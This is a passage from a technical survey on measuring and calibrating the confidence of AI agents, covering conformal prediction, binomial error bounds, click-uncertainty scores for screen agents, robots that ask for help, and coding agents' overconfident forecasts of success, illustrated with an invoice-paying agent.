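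*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025), an earlier study of text models, reached a more favorable conclusion. It found that reasoning models were better calibrated and that their calibration improved as they reasoned. Ordinary models also became better calibrated after seeing three examples of slow, careful reasoning. These results are hard to explain if confidence ignores the reasoning trace. The studies' results may differ because a text question puts all the evidence into words, which the model can go over again as it reasons. When a model misreads a digit in an image, the wrong digit enters the trace as a plain statement, and further reasoning about that statement doesn't correct it. But the studies also used different models and tasks, and a model can be well calibrated overall even if its confidence doesn't respond to a particular error.

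### Reading an agent's trace

Suppose an invoice agent writes that the total is $7,240.00, notes that the supplier has sent large bills before, and concludes that it should pay. These experiments suggest that fluent reasoning that ends without any doubt is weak evidence that the first digit is a 7, because the agent would probably have written much the same thing after misreading it.

Studies of attention suggest why the misreading may persist. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) found that attention to the image peaks in the first few tens of generated tokens and then declines, while attention to the model's own text keeps growing. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) found that reasoning models of the time hallucinated more on general visual benchmarks than comparable models without reasoning, and that longer traces further weakened their focus on the image.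 This pattern fits an agent that reads the total once and then reasons from its own transcript, although attention weights are only a rough guide to what a model uses.

The trace is still useful for finding claims to check. In tests by Pramono and colleagues, 87% to 99% of the unsupported answers they classified relied on details that were not in the video. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) found that when a trace contained no hallucination, the answer almost never did either. Checking the trace's descriptions of the image should therefore be more informative than judging how certain it sounds. The invoice agent could take the $7,240.00 figure from its trace and have a model reread that part of the photograph in a new conversation that contains neither the figure nor the reasoning based on it.

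## Error guarantees for captions, screen clicks and robot plans

An agent needs a cut-off to act on a warning score, but a cut-off chosen by eye gives no guarantee about later errors. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets the cut-off from labeled calibration cases and guarantees a limit on the error rate. It works with any score, but an unreliable score leads to more abstentions.

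### The 90th smallest of 99 scores

Suppose a developer has 99 invoices with known totals. The model divides its confidence among several possible readings of each total, and for each invoice the developer records

s = 1 − confidence in the correct total

and sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest. A new invoice then arrives from the same source. Nobody knows its score yet, because nobody knows its correct total. But nothing sets it apart from the other 99, so its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. The chance that it is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score is therefore at least k/100. For a 10% error rate, the developer takes the 90th smallest. With n cases and an error rate of ε,

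k = (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

Statisticians call this split conformal prediction, because the calibration cases are separate from the model's training data.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.70, the system keeps every reading with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. The readings it keeps will include the correct total at least 90% of the time. Suppose the model assigns a confidence of 0.55 to $7,240.00 and 0.43 to $1,240.00. The system keeps both, so the agent should ask for help. If one reading has a confidence of 0.97, the system keeps only that one and the agent can pay.

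The 90% applies to all invoices together, so the agent could be wrong on more than 10% of the ones it pays. Suppose that 60 of the next 100 invoices have one reading left, and the agent pays those, while the other 40 have several. If all ten misses are among the 60, one payment in six will be wrong.

Stricter limits also require more cases. For a 2% limit, the developer needs at least 49 cases, and with exactly 49 the cut-off is the largest score. With fewer, even the largest score is too strict a cut-off to guarantee the limit, so the system has to keep every reading.

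### No errors in 59 payments

The binomial bound limits the error rate among the cases the system accepts, which is closer to what the invoice agent needs. The developer fixes a cut-off, applies it to independent labeled invoices and counts the mistakes among those it accepts. If the true error rate were R, the chance of no mistakes in n accepted invoices would be (1 − R)ⁿ. For an error rate of 5% and 59 invoices, that is

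0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048

If the error rate were 5% or more, 59 accepted invoices in a row with no mistakes would therefore occur less than 5% of the time, so the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is lower. If there is one mistake, the developer needs 93 accepted invoices to reach the same conclusion. In general, the bound is the highest error rate that would still give a 5% chance of seeing so few mistakes.

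This reasoning assumes that the developer chose the cut-off beforehand. A developer who tries a hundred cut-offs on the same invoices and keeps the loosest one that passes may pick one that passed by luck. The usual remedy is to divide the 5% among all the cut-offs, which makes each test stricter.

### Averages, unfamiliar cases and empty answers

The conformal guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new cases. Some sets of 99 invoices are unusually easy, and about one set in sixteen gives a cut-off that keeps the correct total less than 85% of the time. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) guards against this by using 400 calibration cases and a stricter target. By its formula, a developer with that many cases who wants to be 99% sure of keeping the error rate within 15% has to aim for about 11%.

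An average can also hide poor results on one group. If four fifths of the documents are printed invoices and the rest are crumpled receipts, an overall rate of 90% could mean 98% on the invoices and 58% on the receipts.

The guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the calibration cases. A different phone camera or an update to the model can void it without any visible sign. An agent can also void it through its own actions. If it opens the wrong supplier's page, it may reach screens unlike any in the calibration set, which came from tasks that had gone correctly up to that point.

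An error guarantee is of little use unless the developer also knows how many cases the system answers, because a system that never answers makes no mistakes and so meets any error limit. CLOSE's rank-based threshold, by contrast, controls only how often the system refuses to answer.

### Filtering the claims in a description

*IntroConformal* uses calibration to filter what a model writes about an image. It splits each response into separate claims and asks the same model whether each claim is true of the image, yes or no. Each claim's score is its self-check probability, and the filter removes every claim that scores below the cut-off.

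The researchers calibrated each combination of model and task on 400 labeled responses. For each possible cut-off, they computed the share of false claims among those left in each response, took the average and added a safety margin:

margin = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) = √(2.30 / 800) = 0.054

Here n is 400 and δ, the accepted chance that the bound fails, is 10%. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which also works when a response is partly wrong, such as when one claim in four is false. To meet a 10% target, the calibration average must therefore be 4.6% or less. However, the method may try up to 20,000 cut-offs, and correcting for this search raises the guaranteed limit on false claims from 10% to 17%, with 90% confidence.

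The table shows results on about 100 test images per task. The earlier filter scores claims by how well CLIP matches them to the image. The last column counts only responses that still had at least one claim.

| Task and model | AUROC of yes/no score | Left empty by CLIP filter | Left empty by yes/no filter | False claims, all responses | False claims, non-empty responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
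| Photographs, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.82 | 57% | 25% | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Photographs, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.70 | 30% | 0% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Invoices, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.73 | 77% | 40% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| Invoices, Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.68 | 68% | 53% | 2.0% | 4.3% |

The yes/no score was the best signal in every test. Average token probability never exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, and a score based on comparing hidden states from middle and late layers stayed between 0.49 and 0.58.

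The method counts an empty response as having no false claims, which lowers the reported error rate. On LLaVA's invoice responses, both filters satisfied the guarantee, even though the share of false claims in the non-empty responses was higher than the user asked for. The filter left 40% of the responses empty, and an average of 12.5% of the claims in the rest were false. The CLIP filter's reported error rate was 7.3%, but it left 77% of the responses empty, and about 32% of the claims in the rest were false.

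The yes/no filter also deleted between seven and eight true claims for every false one it removed from Qwen3-VL-8B's descriptions. That may be acceptable in a caption, but an invoice agent that loses the due date and the supplier's name along with one invented item has little information left for processing the invoice.

The guarantee also depends on accurate labels. GPT-5.4 labeled the invoice claims, and in a check that also included captions, one person agreed with 86% of its labels. Random labeling mistakes make the method more cautious. When the researchers flipped 5% of the calibration labels for LLaVA's photographs, the share of empty responses rose from 25% to 54%, while the share of false claims fell. A labeler that consistently misses one kind of error is more dangerous, because the method would then choose a cut-off that is too loose.

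### Why a click needs its own score

An agent that operates software has to turn an instruction such as "press Approve" into a point on the screen. The points (502, 310) and (505, 312) probably hit the same button, but (602, 310) may hit a different one, even though it differs from (502, 310) by only one digit. Ordinary answer agreement would count both (505, 312) and (602, 310) as disagreeing with (502, 310), and average token entropy gives uncertainty about a coordinate's last digit as much weight as uncertainty about its first.

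Wang, Fan and Wang (2026), in *SafeGround*, measure how far repeated clicks spread across the screen. The model answers ten times at a temperature of 1, and software groups nearby clicks into regions. Suppose the regions have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. SafeGround combines three measures of spread:

- **Ambiguity between the top two regions:** 1 − (0.6 − 0.3)/0.6 = 0.50
- **Entropy, scaled so that its maximum is 1:** 0.90/ln 3 = 0.82
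- **Lack of concentration:** 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54

The last measure has a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, so the uncertainty score is 0.59. The method needs only the clicks, so it also works on closed models.

Wang and colleagues tested six open-weight models on ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of 1,581 instructions for professional software with crowded screens. Their score's AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.82. It was 0.02 to 0.05 higher than the AUROC of average token probability on the four models where they could compute both.

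They then used the binomial bound to find the loosest cut-off that kept the error rate among accepted clicks below a chosen limit, with 95% confidence. Over 100 random splits of the data, the average error rate stayed within the limit. However, the rule as written searches many cut-offs on the same cases without correcting for this, so the true confidence may be lower than 95%.

The error limits were very loose. In tests where the system passed doubtful clicks to Gemini 3 Pro, the strictest limit was 34%, and one of the six models could not meet even 42%. The models miss about half of the targets on this benchmark, and sometimes all ten clicks land close together in the wrong place. Any cut-off on spread that rejects such a mistake would also reject correct clicks.

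Passing doubtful clicks to Gemini still helped the model Holo1.5-7B. With the 34% limit, the two together hit 58.7% of the targets, compared with 52.4% for Holo alone and 53.3% for Gemini alone. The smaller Holo1.5-3B with Gemini reached 53.4%, almost the same as Gemini alone. The guarantee covers only the clicks that the first model makes itself. In both cases more than 40% of all clicks were still wrong, which is too many for such a system to press a payment button safely.

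### Hundreds, tens and units

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?*, estimate a click's uncertainty from a single answer. Many models write each coordinate as three digits, one token each. A mistake of one in the hundreds digit moves the click by 100 units, whereas the same mistake in the units digit moves it by one and usually leaves it on the same button. Place-aware coordinate entropy, or PACE, therefore weights the entropy H of each digit by its place value:

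uncertainty = (100 × H_hundreds + 10 × H_tens + 1 × H_units) / 111

The table shows two clicks by the model EvoCUA-8B. Li and colleagues report the entropies of the hundreds and units digits and both averages. The entropies of the tens digits can be calculated from these.

| Click | Hundreds | Tens | Units | Plain average | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.19 | 1.75 | 2.29 | 1.41 | 0.35 |
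| Wrong | 2.06 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 1.90 |

The plain average makes the correct click look more doubtful than the wrong one, and PACE reverses the order. When asked, the model gave each click a 0.98 probability of being correct.

On ScreenSpot-Pro, PACE had the highest AUROC of 13 scores on all three of the main models tested.

| Score | EvoCUA-8B | MAI-UI-8B | UGround-V1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
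| Stated confidence from 1 to 10 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Self-check probability | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| SafeGround, 10 samples | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Plain average over coordinate digits | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| PACE | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

Most of the gain comes from looking only at the coordinate digits in the response. Weighting the digits adds about 0.02. The hundreds digits alone do nearly as well as PACE, averaging 0.847 against 0.851. They are less useful when the click is already close to the target, where the tens digit is usually the most useful.

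An uncertainty score that ranks clicks well overall can still be unreliable for the clicks it rates as most certain. Of the 5% of EvoCUA's clicks with the lowest uncertainty, 98% were correct. For UI-TARS-7B-DPO, only 41% of the equivalent clicks were correct, compared with 64% of the 20% with the lowest uncertainty. An agent using this model would therefore have been less accurate if it had acted only on the most certain 5% of clicks than if it had acted on the most certain 20%.

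PACE requires token probabilities and a fixed three-digit scale. EvoCUA's results seem to cover only clicks in that format. EvoCUA was right on about 55% of those clicks, compared with 35% on the whole benchmark. PACE ranks clicks without estimating the probability of an error, so it needs calibration before it can support any guarantee.

### Which click score to believe

In the SafeGround study, Wang and colleagues found that the spread of sampled clicks predicts errors better than average token probability does, while Li and colleagues found the reverse on all three of their main models. The two studies have no models in common, and they also judged different clicks. Wang and colleagues judged one of the ten sampled clicks, drawn at random, while Li and colleagues judged the model's single most likely click. If most samples agree and a few stray, a random draw may pick a stray while the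 most likely click is still right. The spread should therefore predict errors in the random click better than errors in the most likely one. Li and colleagues' test is closer to practice, because most agents would use the most likely click.

A larger comparison from June 2026 suggests that neither result will hold for every model. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* tested 27 scores on four open-weight models and four datasets of single clicks. It also tested eight of those scores on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Scores based on hidden states, mostly trained probes, were best in 13 of the 16 pairings of open-weight model and dataset, with AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89.

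For the closed models, in six of the twelve combinations the best signal was the share of repeated clicks that landed near the main one, and in the other six it was stated confidence. On ScreenSpot-v2, an easier dataset, stated confidence scored as high as 0.97 for Gemini but no more than 0.65 for Claude. The Gemini figure may be unreliable because Gemini omitted its confidence in about half of its responses to one of the prompts.

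The researchers also ranked the scores in each combination and compared the rankings, where a correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average correlation was 0.79 for the same open-weight model on different datasets, 0.69 for different open-weight models on the same dataset, and 0.08 between a large open-weight Qwen model and the closed models. A developer can therefore usually keep the same score when the kind of screen changes, but should test again after changing the model. Developers should not choose a score for a closed model based on results from open-weight ones.

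The best score also depends on whether the aim is to predict that a click will miss or how far it will miss. The same score was best for both aims in only two of the 16 open-weight combinations. The benchmark collected only five ordinary samples per instruction, so it left SafeGround out of its main comparison. In a side test that added clicks from reworded instructions and altered images, versions of SafeGround best predicted the size of a miss in four of five combinations. The spread of clicks may be better for estimating how far off a click is than for detecting that it is wrong.

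### A guarantee the size of the screen

The same benchmark used conformal prediction to draw a disk around each click, sized so that it should contain the target's center 90% of the time. The simplest version measures the distance between click and target in each calibration case and uses roughly the 90th percentile of those distances as the radius.

On ScreenSpot-v2, the radius was 132 to 269 pixels for the open-weight models, but on ScreenSpot-Pro it was 833 to 1,547 pixels. Even the smallest ScreenSpot-Pro disk would cover about a quarter of a 3,840 × 2,160 screen, so knowing the right button is somewhere inside it hardly helps an agent. Making the disk smaller for confident clicks and larger for doubtful ones reduced one model's average radius from 1,469 to 1,076 pixels, which is still far too large to be useful.

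For Gemini 3.1 Pro on ScreenSpot-Pro, the disks contained the target's center 88.4% of the time when the aim was 90%, and 92.6% when it was 95%. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* attributes the shortfall to differences between the calibration and test cases. The shortfall is small, but it occurred even though both sets of cases came from the same benchmark.

Limiting the error rate among accepted clicks was also difficult on ScreenSpot-Pro. With a limit of 20%, only the best scores, such as those from trained probes, gave a usable cut-off. Weaker scores rejected too many clicks or failed the validity check.

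### KnowNo, a robot that asks

KnowNo, the method of Ren and colleagues, was an early use of conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask for help. In one example, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one. A text model reads a written description of the scene and proposes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then picks one of the five by letter, and the probabilities it assigns to the letters serve as confidences. KnowNo keeps every option whose confidence is above the conformal cut-off. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

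Here the guarantee covers the robot and the person together. If the person answers correctly, the plan fails only when the kept options don't include the right step, and the cut-off limits how often that happens.

Tasks with several steps need a different calibration because each action changes what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues treat a whole task as one case and assign it the lowest confidence that the model gave to the correct action at any step. If that value is above the cut-off, the correct action was among the options at every step. The robot can therefore use one cut-off throughout, and the guarantee covers the whole task. The calibration tasks show the situations that follow correct actions, which are similar to those the robot sees as long as it has acted correctly so far.

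In an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, the robot's plans were right 87% of the time, compared with 62% without help. The robot asked for help in 67% of cases, compared with 81% under a simpler rule that had the same success rate. Another test replaced the model with GPT-3.5, which was biased toward certain letters. The guarantee still held, with 87% success, because the robot asked people for help more often, in 86% of cases.

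In a multi-step sorting task, 76% of the plans were right, against a target of 75%. The robot asked for help at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials, so someone would have had to stand by almost all the time.

KnowNo assumes that the written description of the scene is correct and that the robot can carry out its plan. In the kitchen, 87% of the robot's plans were right, but it completed only 76% of the tasks. If the robot had misidentified the metal bowl as plastic from its camera image, the calibration would not have protected against the error.

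### Looking again or refusing to act

*Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Bhatt, Yang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this weakness by giving a driving robot separate confidence scores for what it sees and what it plans to do. If its confidence in what it sees is low, the robot looks again by turning the camera, switching to another one or waiting a moment. If its confidence in the plan is low, it does not carry out the plan.

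The confidence in what the robot sees is calculated from an image classifier's probabilities and 3,000 labeled calibration objects in a driving simulator. Suppose the classifier gives 0.75 to "stop sign" and 0.20 to its second choice. The second choice has an s of 1 − 0.20 = 0.80, so a conformal cut-off that removes it removes every label with an s of 0.80 or more. If the correct label had an s below 0.80 for 92% of the calibration objects, the confidence in "stop sign" is 0.92.

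This number is better understood as a calibrated score than as a guaranteed minimum chance of being right, which is how Bhatt and colleagues interpret it. Conformal prediction requires the error rate to be fixed before the new case arrives, and here it depends on the case.

The vision-language model assesses whether its own plan obeys ten traffic rules, such as always waiting for pedestrians. To calibrate this assessment, software turns plans for 400 simulated scenes into sequences of states, and a program called a model checker tests them against the rules. This check is too slow to run on the road, so the robot uses the calibrated assessment instead.

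The researchers tested the system on 50 real driving scenes, with LLaVA-1.5-7B as the planner and a cut-off of 0.7 for both scores.

| System | Confidence in what it sees | Confidence in the plan | Estimated chance of obeying the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.84 | 0.28 | – |
| Original model, looking again | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Trained on plans that passed the rules | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
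| Same, but only with clear images | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Looking again made the robot more confident about the scene but hardly improved its plans. Training the model on 800 simulated images with plans that the checker had approved improved them much more. In one scene with a red light, pedestrians and no stop sign, the robot was told to turn right at the stop sign. The original model planned to turn immediately. After training with clear images, it planned to wait for a green light first.

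Four of the final model's 50 plans broke a rule, but the robot would not have carried them out because all four had a confidence below 0.7. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since the robot would have carried out at most 46 plans. Finding no violations in 46 plans shows only that the violation rate is below about 6%, with 95% confidence (binomial bound). The calibration scenes were also simulated, while the test scenes were real.

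Separating the two confidences doesn't make them independent. The model checker takes the list of objects in the scene as given, so if a pedestrian is missing from that list, a plan to drive on can satisfy every rule. An invoice agent could make the same kind of mistake by correctly applying its payment limit to a misread total.

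## Agents' confidence over tasks of many steps

Suppose an agent takes 20 steps to process an invoice and gets each step right 95% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance that it gets all of them right is

0.95²⁰ = 0.36

In practice, the steps depend on each other, so agents that get 95% of steps right can differ widely in how many tasks they complete without a mistake. If all the mistakes fall in the same 5% of tasks, the agent completes the other 95% without a mistake. If the agent makes exactly one mistake in every 20-step task, it completes none without a mistake. Perfectly calibrated confidence in each step is therefore not enough to calculate the chance that the whole task succeeds. Lin and colleagues make the same point with their own counterexample, and they found in real runs that errors at different steps are linked.

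The link arises partly because an agent builds on what it has already written. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes how an agent treats an uncertain step as fact once that step enters its history. If the invoice agent misreads the total at step 3, it may then fill in the payment form, check the spending limit and write the ledger entry without further error, but with the wrong amount. Its confidence in those later steps can be high, and justified if the misread total is taken as correct.

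Dependence between steps can also help, because a later step can undo or reveal an earlier mistake. An agent that opens the wrong supplier's page can go back without harming the task, and an agent that has misread something may discover the error when it looks up the purchase order.

### Adding up actions and observations

Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, propose a general formula for the uncertainty U of a whole trajectory:

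U(trajectory) = U(start) + Σ_i [U(action i | history) + U(observation i | action i, history)]

The first term covers the task and the user's opening request. Each step adds the uncertainty about the agent's next action and about the observation that results. The formula follows from the rules of probability if U is entropy or negative log-likelihood, because the probabilities of successive events multiply and their logarithms add. With only one action and no observation, the formula reduces to the uncertainty of the question plus that of a single answer.

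For example, suppose the invoice agent looks up the purchase order (probability 0.9), receives a reply (0.5), makes the payment (0.95) and receives a confirmation (0.99). Excluding the start, the total negative log-likelihood is 0.11 + 0.69 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.86.

The example also shows the formula's main weakness, which is that a useful check can raise the uncertainty score. The lookup settled whether the total was $1,240.00 or $7,240.00, yet it added 0.80 to the sum. An agent that paid without checking, with the same probabilities for the last two events, would score only 0.06 and look far more certain. Oh and colleagues therefore sketch a version for when the agent asks a question or consults a tool, which subtracts from the uncertainty the amount of information the reply gives about the user's request. They tested existing scores but not this version.

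The observation terms are hard to estimate because the agent does not know how likely each reply was. Oh and colleagues compared an agent's estimates of how predictable a simulated user's messages were with the probabilities from the model that played the user, and found that the two differed markedly. A separate model instructed to predict the next message often came closer to those probabilities.

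Even a good estimate of the action terms can mislead, because uncertainty can be high when an error is unlikely. For example, an agent may be uncertain whether to check the supplier's name or the date first, although either order would work. Oh and colleagues also say that their formulation may not suit tools that return false information, and they leave agents that operate graphical interfaces to future work.

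### Customer-service tasks

Oh and colleagues tested three simple scores on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated customer through conversation and tool calls. They used 114 retail tasks, which involve orders, returns and addresses, and 114 telecom tasks, which involve faults with a phone or its connection. Each agent tried every task once and worked only with text.

The researchers averaged each score over all the agent's actions and left out the observations, so they tested common practice more than the full formula. The table gives the AUROC for telling failed tasks from successful ones.

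| Agent and tasks | Success rate | Negative log-likelihood | Token entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 51% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 52% | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 45% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 96% | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Only GPT-4.1's telecom scores had a statistically significant correlation with the outcome. The last row is weak evidence because Kimi failed only about four of the telecom tasks. In the telecom tasks, uncertainty fell more sharply toward the end of failed runs than of successful ones, so an agent can become more certain of its actions before it fails.

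### Loops, stalls and detours

An agent may be confident in every action and still fail at its task. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) found that sequence probability and stated confidence were not enough to identify failing runs. The steps at which runs failed tended to repeat earlier ones without making progress, a pattern that can be detected only by comparing several steps.

*TRACER* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a score for τ²-bench designed to detect episodes such as loops, incoherent tool use, and misunderstandings between agent and user. Its AUROC was up to 37.1% higher than that of other scores, a relative increase about the size of a rise from 0.55 to 0.75.

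In *GroundControl*, the same research group (Darabi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on vision-language models, using 300 navigation tasks such as finding an object from a first-person view. Their method uses a Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a changing quantity, to predict the agent's next distance to the goal from the recent trend. The score rises when the actual distance differs from the prediction. It also rises when the agent makes little progress, moves away from the goal, takes detours or reverses its last move.

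With GPT-4o as the agent, this score ranked failed runs above successful ones almost perfectly, and far better than action entropy did. But a run counts as successful if the agent gets within one meter of the goal, and the score includes how much of the distance the agent covered by the end, so it already contains much of the outcome it is supposed to predict. Also, an agent searching for an object in an unfamiliar building would not know the distance to it.

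An agent that processes invoices has no distance to measure, but its software could count repeated clicks on the same button or unchanged screenshots. These counts would probably catch an agent stuck on a login page, but they would miss one that misreads a total and continues to payment without getting stuck.

### Forecasts by coding agents

A more direct approach is to ask an agent how likely it is to succeed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, did this with three models on 100 programming tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. One agent wrote the code, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance that the code would pass the tests. The second agent made its estimate before the work began, during it, or after reading the finished code. In a further version, it had to search for bugs before estimating. It could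 read files but not run anything.

| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the task | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average forecast after the task | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average forecast after a bug search | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the task | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the task | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
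| AUROC after a bug search | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Every average forecast was far too high. Forecasts made before the task separated successes from failures slightly better than forecasts made after it, even though the later ones could use the finished code. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible code reassures the reviewer. In one case, an agent put the chance of success at 45% beforehand because the task required an exact setting that it could not look up. After reading a neat solution, the reviewing agent put it at 82%, but the code failed. With only 100 tasks, the differences in AUROC are within the margin of error.

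The search for bugs lowered GPT's confidence equally on good and bad code. Rescaling GPT's ordinary forecasts reduced the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 after the bug search, so the search added nothing that rescaling could not. Gemini's and Claude's confidence fell more on code that failed, as it should if the search is useful, but these differences could be due to chance. The search raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52 per task.

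Drops in confidence during a task were no better at predicting failure. Claude's average forecast of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a run to 17% three quarters of the way through, and it fell slightly more in runs that succeeded than in runs that failed. An agent that stopped whenever its confidence dropped would have abandoned many runs that would have succeeded.

### Early warnings in research tasks

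*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tracked confidence through much longer tasks. Five open-weight models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, searched the web to answer difficult questions, using up to 80 tool calls per attempt. The questions came from English and Chinese versions of BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find, and from the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam. Each model stated its confidence from 0 to 100 at every step.

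Halfway through, average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the attempts went on to succeed. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65%, which was still much too high. Stated confidence improved far more at ranking successful attempts above failed ones than it did in calibration. Its AUROC was about 0.60 at the halfway point, below 0.70 when 90% of the steps were complete, and 0.85 at the last step. Token probabilities did worse throughout. Combining five signals did not improve early prediction of failure, and using the lowest confidence so far raised the halfway AUROC only to 0.62.

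Flagging every attempt with confidence below 90% at the halfway point would have caught 96% of the failures, but only 64% of the flagged attempts failed. Flagging at random would have been nearly as accurate, since 62% of all attempts failed. At the last step, the same cut-off would have caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged attempts failed.

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to changes of direction. An agent looking for a headmaster who taught a Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador first searches for the ambassador, then for the laureate, then for both together. Its confidence in the first search has little to do with its final answer. On the English BrowseComp questions, 87% of attempts contained at least one change of direction, and the average was 8.5. In the five steps before the last change, confidence was only weakly correlated with success. The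 correlation grew steadily over the five steps after it.

If this explanation is right, early warnings should work better in tasks where an agent cannot easily start again. Li and colleagues tested this on programming tasks in a command line, where each command can change files that later steps depend on. The agents switched direction less often, and the AUROC at the halfway point was between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models.

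These figures are better than those of Kaddour and colleagues, although both studies include programming. This may be partly because the command-line agents saw the results of their own commands, while Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers could only read the code. Confidence seems to be more informative when the model has evidence from outside its own text.

Both studies used agents that worked with text, so applying their findings to visual agents is an inference. An agent that searches through screenshots for the right invoice can change direction as freely as one that searches the web, so its early confidence may be just as uninformative. The best time to ask for its confidence is probably after it has finished searching but before it pays the invoice, because asking after the last step would be too late to prevent a wrong payment.

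### Calibration from the whole trajectory

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, train a small separate model to judge a finished run. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, records the probability of every token the agent wrote and summarizes the run in 48 numbers. These cover four things:

- how confidence changes from one step to the next
- how much it varies within a step
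- how confident the agent was at the first and last steps
- how many steps and tokens the run took

A logistic regression, the formula used in the simplest probes, then turns the 48 numbers into a probability of success. It learns its weights from runs with known outcomes. Because such runs are expensive to collect, Zhang and colleagues wanted a model that could learn from a few hundred. In tests with 100 to 400 runs, the regression was more accurate and more stable than neural networks trained on the same data. A second version, which sets many of the weights to zero, usually did best.

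The table compares that version with simpler scores on three of the eight benchmarks: short factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Each cell gives the calibration error, then the AUROC.

| Score | SimpleQA | GPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.12 / 0.66 | 0.45 / 0.59 | 0.66 / 0.61 |
| Token probability at the last step | 0.10 / 0.70 | 0.42 / 0.61 | 0.69 / 0.60 |
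| Same, rescaled | 0.07 / 0.70 | 0.14 / 0.61 | 0.44 / 0.63 |
| Holistic Trajectory Calibration | 0.07 / 0.75 | 0.10 / 0.71 | 0.03 / 0.64 |

On GPQA, the method improved both calibration and ranking. On HLE, calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.03, but AUROC hardly changed. The agents seldom succeeded on HLE, so a model that forecast a low chance of success for every question would also have a small calibration error.

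The weights show that the most useful single feature most often came from the first or last step. On GPQA, features from those two steps were the most useful, while on SimpleQA the useful features were spread across the run.

A calibrator trained on one kind of task can fail badly on another. One trained on SimpleQA worked as well on HotpotQA, another set of factual questions, as one trained on HotpotQA itself. But on GPQA its calibration error was 0.30, compared with 0.10 for one trained on GPQA. A calibrator trained on seven benchmarks together transferred better to an eighth, GAIA, which tests planning and tool use. Its calibration error was 0.12, slightly better than the 0.14 from training on GAIA itself, but its AUROC was worse (0.65 against 0.69).

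The benchmarks consist mainly of text questions. The method could in principle be used with a vision-language model, but like other scores based on token probabilities, it cannot run on many closed models and might well miss a confident misreading of an image. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) instead estimates a coding agent's success from its hidden states over the whole run.

*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) describes an alternative method that needs neither internal access nor training. The method breaks the claim that the agent succeeded into smaller claims, estimates confidence in each from evidence in the trajectory, and combines the estimates. If the task was to pay an invoice, the smaller claims might be that the agent read the total correctly, chose the right supplier and paid only once. A reviewer could then see which claims had low confidence.

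### Training on the eventual outcome

Another remedy is to train the agent itself. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, adapts the Brier reward that Damani and colleagues used for single answers. The agent states a confidence c at every step, and training compares each one with the outcome of the whole attempt, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

reward = 1 − (c − outcome)²

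If an attempt eventually fails, a first step with 80% confidence receives a reward of 0.36 and one with 20% receives 0.96. Training with GRPO already requires several attempts at each task, so no extra attempts are needed to get the outcomes. This approach also doesn't require deciding whether each step was correct, which is often unclear when a task has many solutions.

Hathidara first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on recorded attempts in three text-only environments. The AUROC of step confidence rose from 0.52 to 0.68 in household tasks (ALFWorld), from 0.58 to 0.72 in adventure games (TextWorld) and from 0.46 to 0.85 in a simulated shop (WebShop).

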